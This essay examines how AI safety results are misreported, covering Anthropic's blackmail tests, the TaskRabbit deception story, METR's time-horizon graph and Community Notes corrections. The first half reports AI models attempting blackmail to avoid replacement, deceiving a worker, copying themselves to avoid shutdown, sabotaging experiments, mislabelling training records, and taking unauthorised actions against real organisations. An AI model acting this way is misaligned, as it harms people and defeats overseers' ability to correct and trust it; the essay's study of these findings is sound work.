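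The researchers deliberately closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that anyone who took over the executive's job would do the same. The researchers kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, then gave the finished prompts to the other models.

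Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of this version, the source of the famous 96% figure. The figure is not an average across the 16 models or an estimate of how often Claude blackmails its users. Anthropic knew of no such case outside its tests. The table gives the rates for some of the models as the researchers removed the conditions.

| Model | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
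|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 0% |

The conflicting goal was essential for GPT-4.1 but made little difference to Opus 4. The claim that "AI models blackmail people only if you give them a goal" is therefore true of some models and false of others. The results are also evidence against calling the blackmail a brittle corner case, since prompts tuned on two Claude models also produced blackmail in most of the other models.

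The researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". In real use, a model would usually have better options and might talk to someone instead. They also noted that the prompts placed all the important facts close together, which may have suggested to the model that it was meant to use the affair.

Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quoted the caveat about forced choices at length. But the full headline applied the 96% to models whose "goals or existence" were threatened, whereas Opus 4 reached that rate only when both were. Nolan also called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate, but it was the lowest only among the five models in the study's first chart. Seven of the other 11 models had lower rates.

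Later retellings were less precise. Longreads' *Why AI Breaks Bad* (2025), a short introduction to a *Wired* feature, said the models went "straight to blackmail" and the results for other companies' models were "exactly the same", though OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted blackmail in 15% of runs. PC Gamer's *Top AI company finds that AIs will choose to merrily asphyxiate humans* covered a separate scenario, which Anthropic's researchers had called "extremely contrived", in which the model could cancel an emergency call and let the executive die. The article told readers that the experiment was fictional, but the headline did not, and the magazine had added the word "merrily".

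### Theatre or stress test?

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares tests like these to improvised theatre, in which researchers set a scene and a chatbot plays along. Its main example is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. In the story, GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked if it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment.

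According to the transcripts, researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. But Harari had not dropped these conditions. His story was nearly identical to the one in OpenAI's system card, which left out the prompts and the human help. A retelling can therefore be faithful and still mislead, if the original document has already lost the conditions. (Four days after publication, Quanta Magazine had to correct its own account of how people had guided the model.)

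The essay also criticises Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of AI, for telling an audience that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it did not want to be shut down. He left out that the researchers had instructed the model to achieve a particular goal at all costs. Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that intelligence doesn't work this way, since a person who goes to fetch coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources. Whichever of them is right about how intelligent systems pursue goals, leaving out the instruction distorted the finding.

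The essay's conclusion has a similar fault. According to it, there is no reason to fear that AI systems will develop a will to live and deceive people to avoid shutdown, "unless, of course, we tell them to". But a model evidently doesn't need to be told to survive before it will attempt blackmail. In the version of the blackmail test with only a threat of replacement, nobody gave Opus 4 a goal, and according to the emails the new system had the same priorities, yet Opus 4 still attempted blackmail in 86% of runs. That doesn't prove that it wanted to live, because Anthropic's researchers thought that faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up may have contributed, and could not tell how much.

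Some LessWrong users objected that blackmail was a defensible choice in a story written to make it the only way to prevent something worse. One compared the study to giving a model a trolley problem and then announcing that AI can choose murder. An Anthropic researcher replied that the team had wanted an existence proof, and that the study showed models would blackmail someone without being told to, despite training meant to prevent this. The researcher thought this was unacceptable even in a very strange situation, and pointed out that without the conflicting goal, the model was defending only itself and not some higher purpose.

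Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the exercise was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". This partly supports the charge of theatre, though a test can be both dramatic and informative. It also helps explain the distortions in retellings, because people remember a threat to reveal an affair much better than the emails that closed off every other option.

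Defenders of the tests can distort the findings too. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a LessWrong post, admits that the scenarios took hundreds of attempts to develop and hardly resemble real use. But it also describes the rates as "remarkably similar" across all the companies, although the rate for Meta's model was about zero.

The most useful criticism came from a LessWrong user who disliked the original scenario and wrote more realistic ones, in which a company was switching one of its products from Opus 4 to a rival model. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only 1 of 30 runs, but it tried to undermine the switch in about half, for instance by leaking the affair or inventing technical problems. The critic found this more alarming than Anthropic's results.

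The critic then removed a line that asked the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals. In ten new runs of one version, Opus 4 seemed to be trying to help every time. Removing the same line from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail. The innocent-looking line was therefore a condition of the misbehaviour in only one of the scenarios, a difference that dismissing both as theatre would not have revealed.

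When someone later asked on LessWrong whether anyone had debunked the study, another user summarised the matter well by answering that no one had, but that the behaviour appeared only when the model had no other options. Debunking the study would mean showing that the models had not behaved as reported, but its critics mostly accepted the results and disputed their significance.

Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario 500 times with an added instruction telling Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it called the situation real, and in 6.5% of those in which it called it a test. The researchers warned that what a model writes about its beliefs may not match what drives its behaviour. Still, the result does not support the idea that models misbehave only because they think they are in a test or a story.

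Tests can also harm outsiders. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but the models had internet access by mistake.

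### Blaming science fiction

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail. They considered whether some of its training had accidentally encouraged such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When put in charge of an email account, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The researchers thought its expectations about AI had "most likely" come from science fiction.

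They had some evidence for this. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training it on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on both these stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that fiction caused the bad behaviour, because the stories could have helped even if the cause was something else.

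Anthropic's public summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had attempted blackmail in this test. It added that Anthropic's methods still could not rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own.

Journalists quoted a sentence from Anthropic's post on X, which traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The sentence left out the finding that Anthropic's own safety training data had a gap. Headlines followed, including Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Within a few days, Elon Musk joked on X, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, and added, "Maybe me too."

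*'Maybe me too'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported Musk's joke as an acceptance of blame. It also said that "across 16 models, Claude threatened blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios". But most of the 16 models were not Claude, and the 96% was a share of repeated runs of one scenario.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) was more careful with the number, noting that it was not a real-world rate. But it described the remedy as stories in which AI characters faced "the same kinds of cornering scenarios" and chose differently. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios similar to the test, examples of good behaviour alone reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding good reasons to the examples reduced it to 3%, but the researchers worried that such training might teach the model to pass the test without making it much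 safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never attempted blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5. The Next Web's version leaves out the interesting discovery that stories unlike the test also worked.

### The summer 2026 follow-up

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four new failures in simulated workplaces. Models secretly altered an experiment, helped a company founder hide fraud, mislabelled records of other models' behaviour, and coached an employee to leak confidential information.

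The researchers seem to have learned from the earlier retellings. They write in their summary that "these are not real-world incidents", and they warn several times against using the results to rank models. They ran most scenarios only 20 times per model and often developed a scenario by trying it on particular models, which makes those models look worse.

A company's rivals could quote a test result without its conditions. A rival of Google could report that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs between them. Anthropic's rivals could cite a test in which Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when the correct one would have helped train future models to stop refusing certain requests on ethical grounds. With a stricter definition of the labels, the rate fell to 6.7%, though the model then usually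 gave no valid label. The researchers had also chosen records of behaviour that Claude models tend to be sensitive to, so the comparison with other companies' models was not fair.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on the leaking scenario in July. The article said near the top that the chief executive was fictional, that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, and that this raises doubts about what the scenarios can prove. The lead researcher replied that the findings still exposed serious gaps in control and accountability. The phrase "overruled a fictional CEO" slightly overstated what happened, because in the case study Claude went around the company's leaders and the company released its new model anyway. But the article gave readers the main conditions and an objection, so a short news report can evidently include them.

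By then, something similar had also happened outside the simulations. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of a widely used software library after he rejected its contribution. The agent was trying to pressure him into changing his mind. One incident is little evidence of how common such behaviour is, but it makes the claim that this only happens in contrived tests harder to defend.

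The reassuring results have conditions too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the original scenario, but it did in about 7% of runs when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented its awareness of being tested.

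## How a measurement is misread: METR's time-horizon graph

A graph is even easier to take out of context than a test result, because people can share the picture without the definitions behind it. The best-known graph in AI comes from METR, the testing organisation where Lawrence Chan works. It shows each leading model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Time horizons have grown from a few seconds at most in 2019 to many hours now. Many people misread them as how long a model can work alone.

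### How METR makes the graph

METR starts by paying professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. Until mid-2026 it used a set of 228 tasks, the longest of which took people about 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task. METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average does. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on experts' estimates.

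AI models then attempt the same tasks, and software marks the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model gets six attempts at each task, and staff check for cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the time the task takes people, t. One way to write it is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(h / t)

The left side is the log-odds of success. The slope, β, is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%.

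Suppose a model has a horizon of 5 hours, and assume for illustration that β is 1, so the log-odds of success fall by one for each unit increase in the natural log of task time. The odds of success are then the horizon h divided by the task time t. For a 1.25-hour task, the odds are 5 / 1.25 = 4, or four successes for every failure, which is a success rate of 80%. For a 10-hour task, they are 5 / 10 = 0.5, which is a success rate of 33%.

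Real slopes vary from model to model. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. With the slope in the example, the 80% horizon would have been 34 minutes.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so steady doubling makes a straight line. In the original paper, from March 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

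### Four misreadings

| What people think a 5-hour horizon means | What METR measured |
|---|---|
| The model works alone for 5 hours | The task takes people 5 hours, and a model that succeeds is usually several times faster |
| The model can do any job that takes a person 5 hours | The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that software can mark |
| The model does 5-hour tasks reliably | The model has about a 50% chance of success |
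| The horizon is exactly 5 hours | The horizon is an estimate, and the true value may be much lower or higher |

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, published a note for METR on what people were getting wrong about time horizons. Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and Kwa put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

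The 50% success rate is a simplification. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks the model always completed could rely on it for those, but the graph doesn't show which ones they are.

Kwa illustrated false precision with Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and recalculating the horizon each time. The interval was wide partly because METR had too few long tasks that could challenge the model. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought it made little sense to care whether one model was 10% or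 20% ahead of another.

Kwa also warned against assuming that people can hand over to AI any task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

### From a thread on X to the newspapers

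METR announced the graph in a thread on X. It spread quickly there and reached the *Financial Times* within weeks. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. In that scenario, the time horizon grows faster than a straight line on METR's graph. The *New York Times* later compared the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, used the graph in a viral essay. Nguyen and Fithian credit the graph with helping to inspire calls to slow AI development, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

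People often repeated the time horizon without the 50% success rate attached to it. The newsletter Natural 20 correctly explained that the vertical axis shows human time, then wrote that Opus 4.5 could "reliably complete" tasks of over five hours. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, used the word "reliably" on the same page as the 50% success rate. Leaving out the success rate distorts the result in the same way as leaving the closed-off alternatives out of a blackmail headline.

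Natural 20 also gave a horizon of 14.5 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) put it at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Two days before Cotra's post, METR had corrected a mistake in its calculations, which probably explains the difference. The correction was small compared with the confidence interval, which still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR is partly to blame, because its blog post summarised the measure as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and left out the success rate. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised most of the technical paper as careful but complained that METR's blog and tweets had dropped its qualifications. People on X went further than METR. One predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks that take over an hour,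 though METR had tested only software tasks.

### Objections to the study

Other criticisms would apply even if everyone read the graph correctly. *Transformer* published the harshest, Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, although it regularly cites the graph. Witkin mainly criticized the figures for how long the tasks take humans.

METR recruited its testers mostly through its staff's professional contacts and got only about three successful attempts at each task in the largest set. It paid people by the hour, so many could earn more by working slowly, despite bonuses for success and speed. On problems taken from METR's own software, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the testers. Witkin concluded that METR had exaggerated how long the tasks take people, and therefore how capable the models are. About a third of the tasks in the largest set also had public solutions, which models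 may have seen in training.

These problems are serious, but they don't all bias the estimates in the same direction. For example, METR ignored failed human attempts, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for these failures, and the models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

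Many people answered Witkin that errors in the human times hardly matter if they affect every task equally, since they would shift all the horizons without changing the growth rate. Witkin replied that the errors are probably unequal. Specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case the true growth would be slower. Witkin also pointed out that METR's confidence intervals left out uncertainty in the human times, and expected this uncertainty to be enormous.

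ErnestScribbler's analysis mostly favours METR on this point. Including the uncertainty widened the intervals by only 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make a horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is a lot for one model but little for a trend that covers a factor of thousands. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, so Witkin's worry about unequal errors is still partly open.

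Marcus and Davis had the more basic objection that human time is an arbitrary measure of difficulty, because a task can take long for many reasons. Counting the words in a passage takes longer when there are more of them, and Leonard Cohen spent years on a song while Bob Dylan wrote some in an afternoon. They called GPT-4's four-minute horizon meaningless, because one could put together reasonable sets of tasks on which the model would score 50% at 30 seconds or at 20 minutes.

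Nguyen and Fithian later found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well over the whole range of METR's tasks, which counts against Marcus and Davis. But difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's four-minute horizon falls in this range, so Marcus and Davis had picked a good example. Their objection is stronger outside software, where METR itself found little connection between human time and AI success at understanding videos.

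The two statisticians also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's graph. The models' improvement on this test is therefore real, even if "hours" is a slightly misleading name for the units.

Models could still improve more on METR's tasks than on other work. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, AI companies train their models on the same kinds of cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks that METR uses. The post doesn't accuse them of doing this to look good on the graph. But only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered at the time, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably.

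### Objections to its readers

Some of Witkin's evidence is better as a warning to readers than as a criticism of METR. The models in the original paper succeeded at less than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, those most like real work. Witkin thought this should have been the main result. METR had published it, but people were sharing the time-horizon graph instead.

Similarly, the fast engineers knew their own software, while the testers and the models were seeing it for the first time. METR advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who compares the model with an experienced member of the team will expect too much of it.

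In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's graph with new figures on how well models do the work that employees give them. At 80% success, the time horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's graph were 33 and 41 times higher. Naam had to estimate METR's horizons from a different index of AI ability, and critics replied that the index might be a poor substitute and that some of the real tasks might have been impossible. But these faults would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

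Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of its employees.

Naam's title is harsher than this evidence justifies. METR measured performance on tidy tasks and warned that real jobs are messier, so the new figures refute other people's extrapolations from the graph to office work. Naam acknowledges much of this in the article, noting that METR measures benchmark performance and has been working on the problem.

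### The latest figures

By early 2026 models were starting to exceed what the test could measure. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the "most famous chart in AI" might soon be obsolete. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a new version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, though METR mostly had to estimate the human times. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Neither the headline nor the article gives a success rate for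 the one-week figure.

METR also added work that needs judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. The best recent models reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Both articles reported these weaker results prominently, so early coverage of the new graph gave readers more context than early coverage of the old one did. But both also wrote that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, when it showed one every seven months and four was the later rate.

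That change of rate affects extrapolations. In January, Kwa still stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, which implied that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the horizon is 40 hours now and doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach that point in mid-2027. Errors in the human times have little effect on the growth rate, but the rate can still change over time.

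### When a misread graph still informs

One reader of Witkin's article objected to its claim that the graph "cannot be saved". The reader suggested that critics make specific, testable predictions, and thought it would be better to ask how much the graph should change people's minds. This seems right to me, and the answer depends on what a person wants to know.

Someone who wonders whether AI is improving quickly can misunderstand the vertical axis and still reach the right conclusion. According to a Google DeepMind engineer whom Witkin quotes, many people first encounter the argument that AI will matter a great deal through METR's test. Whether the newest model's horizon is three hours or six makes little difference for that purpose. But a manager deciding what to delegate needs the details, because if the manager gives Opus 4.5 a series of five-hour jobs and doesn't check the results, about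 half will be wrong, even if the jobs are as tidy as METR's.

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only weeks later, Cotra did not take the number literally but still decided the forecast had been much too conservative. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was above the best estimate for Opus 4.5.

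Readers can also use the graph to challenge the people who made it famous. When METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a LessWrong user noticed that the curve in *AI 2027* required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and the user doubted that any model would close the gap in time. Someone who knew only the 50% figure, or thought it meant that a model could reliably complete tasks of that length, could not have made this comparison.

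## Corrections, and whether distortion makes researchers less open

A correction publicly states that a particular claim was wrong and gives the right version. METR issued one in early 2026 after finding a mistake in its time-horizon calculations. A rebuttal is an argument against a claim that the person who made it may still believe, such as Marcus's answer to objections to Apple's paper. A clarification adds something a claim left out, without calling the claim wrong. A deletion removes the claim without notifying people who have already read it. Bowman responded to the anger about whistleblowing with both a deletion and a clarification.

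A correction succeeds if the people who saw the error see the correction and change their minds. Suppose 100,000 people read a false claim about a safety test, 20,000 of them later see the correction, and half of those believe it. The correction has worked for 10,000 people, or 10%. It might also reach 200,000 people who never saw the claim, but that wouldn't help anyone the claim had misled.

### How Community Notes works

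Nobody seems to have measured how corrections to claims about AI safety spread. The best evidence about corrections on social media comes from Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's. X shows a note under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula at the centre of the system. In words, it is:

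predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all these quantities from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term explains most of its good ratings, and its helpfulness score stays low. To appear, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and must pass some other tests.

The formula also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. To be approved, a note with 100 ratings needs them to average 0.44 above what the rest of the formula predicts. A note with ten ratings needs an average of 0.76 above, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 1. This stops a few friends from approving a bad note, but it probably also makes notes on specialised subjects harder to approve, because few volunteers can judge a note about, for example, how METR calculates a time horizon.

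Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had failed only on the helpfulness score. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings of the same quality. But 44.3% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

### Few notes, and late ones

Nobody knows what share of misleading posts on X get a Community Note, because nobody has a list of all the misleading posts. The best substitute is to collect false claims first and then look for notes on them. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, did this before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). In ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, which covers popular false claims about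 two hurricanes in 2024, 10% of the claims got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

The share is similarly low among posts that a volunteer has tried to correct. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a finding that 91% of these posts never displayed a note.

Estimates of the usual delay vary, partly because a few very late notes raise the average. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, analysed 1.8 million notes and found that the median delay before a post's first helpful note was 15.3 hours, while the mean was 65.7 hours. Laprevotte cites a mean of 26 hours, and earlier research that found about 80% of a post's engagement came before the note.

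AI has made notes much easier to write. X began allowing automated notes in July 2025. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 88.8% of AI-written notes succeeded once they had enough ratings for a verdict, compared with 68.5% of notes written by people. But the verdicts came only slightly faster, after a median of 6.0 hours instead of 6.3, presumably because people still have to rate the notes.

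### What notes change

The most detailed study of how notes affect sharing, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025), tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. It compared each post that got a note with a weighted mixture of similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, the post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than it otherwise would have. Including the time before the note, the reductions were only 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views, because most of the people who saw the post did so before the note appeared.

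Notes that came early did much better, as the table shows.

| Time from post to note | Change in later reposts | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

Some of this difference may come from the posts themselves, since volunteers may agree more quickly about an obvious fake. But speed must matter a good deal, because a note can't prevent reposts that have already happened.

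These figures apply only to posts that get notes. If one misleading post in ten gets a note, and each note prevents 11.6% of that post's reposts, the system prevents about 1% of all reposts of misleading posts. The figure would be higher if notes go mostly to popular posts. The difference between a note's effect on one post and the system's effect on the whole platform may help explain two findings described in the review *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025). One research team found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, but its later analysis found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

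People who do see a note tend to believe it. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) cites experiments in which notes reduced people's belief in false claims and their willingness to share them. In another experiment, people across the political spectrum trusted notes more than bare warnings that fact-checkers had disputed a post, which suggests that an explanation persuades people better than a label.

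People who saw a post before its note was added are harder to reach. In July 2026 Musk said that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). Hutchinson (2026, *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*) thought X appeared to do this already. Such messages are still a good idea because they are aimed at the people who most need the correction.

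Notes have less effect on people who write misleading posts. The review *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that notes make users more likely to delete a post but also attract angrier replies. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found no meaningful loss of followers. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users who had received a visible note with similar users whose notes never appeared, and found no detectable reduction in later misleading posts.

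### What researchers can do themselves

Preventing an error is better than correcting it, since corrections reach so few of the people who need them. Researchers can put the most important condition in the first sentence, so that readers still see it if people share only the first post of a thread. Someone can still leave the condition out deliberately, but they can't credibly claim to have missed it.

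Publishing transcripts mainly helps people who write corrections. Few people who see a headline will read the transcripts behind it, but journalists and critics can. That is how people learned how much help GPT-4 had received in the TaskRabbit story. Without transcripts, critics can only argue about the researchers' summary.

Once an error has spread, researchers can write a single answer and link to it. One page is easy to update, and supporters can cite it instead of writing their own versions. But Shah found that few readers follow links, so any post with the link should also contain the correction.

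The remaining option is to leave corrections to newsletters. This saves researchers time, and an independent writer may be more credible than a company defending itself. But a newsletter reaches its subscribers, who may not be the people who saw the false claim on X. Newsletters are probably better at telling interested readers how a dispute turned out than at stopping it.

Making a correction matters more than how it is worded. In four experiments, *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* found that every type of correction substantially reduced belief in myths, with only small differences between types. However, in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) showed people false headlines, then a correction that repeated the false detail, gave the true one, or did both. Corrections that did both produced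 the most lasting fall in belief in tests a week or a month later, though people also spent longer reading them.

A researcher following this advice might write, "Claude did not blackmail 96% of its users. It attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of a fictional scenario that gave it no better option." This correction repeats the false claim, and many people advise against doing that.

### Does a rebuttal spread the accusation?

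In September 2026, after a series of attacks on METR, effective altruism and other AI safety groups, a political campaigner offered them advice on the EA Forum's *AI safety* page. The campaigner, who had been communications director for a union and for a mayor during the pandemic, told the groups to answer an accusation once, link to the answer and stop explaining. The campaigner warned against staying silent because it looks like hiding something. The other advice was to concede whatever they can, let respected outsiders defend them, and never quote-post an attack to rebut it.

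The campaigner's main reason was that every rebuttal repeats the accusation to people who haven't heard it, and people believe what they hear repeatedly. Psychologists call this tendency the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found a real but small effect. Repetition raised ratings of truth by 0.37 standard deviations on average, and by 0.17 for news headlines.

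These averages mostly come from studies in which nothing suggested that the statements were false. When something did, people rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones. A rebuttal clearly suggests that a statement is false. However, just labelling a statement false had no reliable effect in the few studies that tested this, so a rebuttal should probably explain what is wrong.

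In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) tested the campaigner's worry using claims that participants were unlikely to know. Some people saw only a fact-check, which repeated the claim and marked it true or false, while others saw nothing. The researchers kept the fact-checks short and, in the first experiment, waited a week before testing people, so that participants might remember a false claim but forget the correction. Across three experiments with 1,718 people, those who saw corrections did not end up with stronger misconceptions than those who saw nothing.

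The campaigner's reason is therefore weak, at least for ordinary factual claims. An accusation about an organisation's motives may work differently, because no single fact can settle it and the organisation has an interest in denying it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found that corrections rarely backfired, but its results were mixed when people had reason to distrust the person making the correction. People may be especially suspicious of a correction that looks self-serving. This supports the advice to concede what is true and let outsiders answer.

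There is also good reason not to quote-post an attack, because doing so shows it to more people, even if none of them believe it. X's ranking software favours posts that it predicts will attract replies. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes arriving more than 47 hours after a post seemed to increase its later views by 13.6% and its later replies by 27.0%, though likes and reposts still fell. A group that answers an old or obscure attack may likewise revive it.

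"Stop explaining" is the most doubtful part of the advice. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that the effects of fact-checks largely faded within two weeks, but that simple reminders made them last longer. A safety group could follow both the campaigner's advice and the evidence by giving the same short answer, with the same link, whenever a new audience asks about the accusation, without arguing with every account that repeats it.

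### Do alarming headlines make companies publish less?

Some people fear that distortion does more lasting harm by discouraging openness than by spreading false beliefs. A company that publishes an alarming test gets frightening headlines and may lose customers' trust, and it could avoid both by keeping the test quiet. Executives will notice this and publish less, so the public will learn less about the models it uses.

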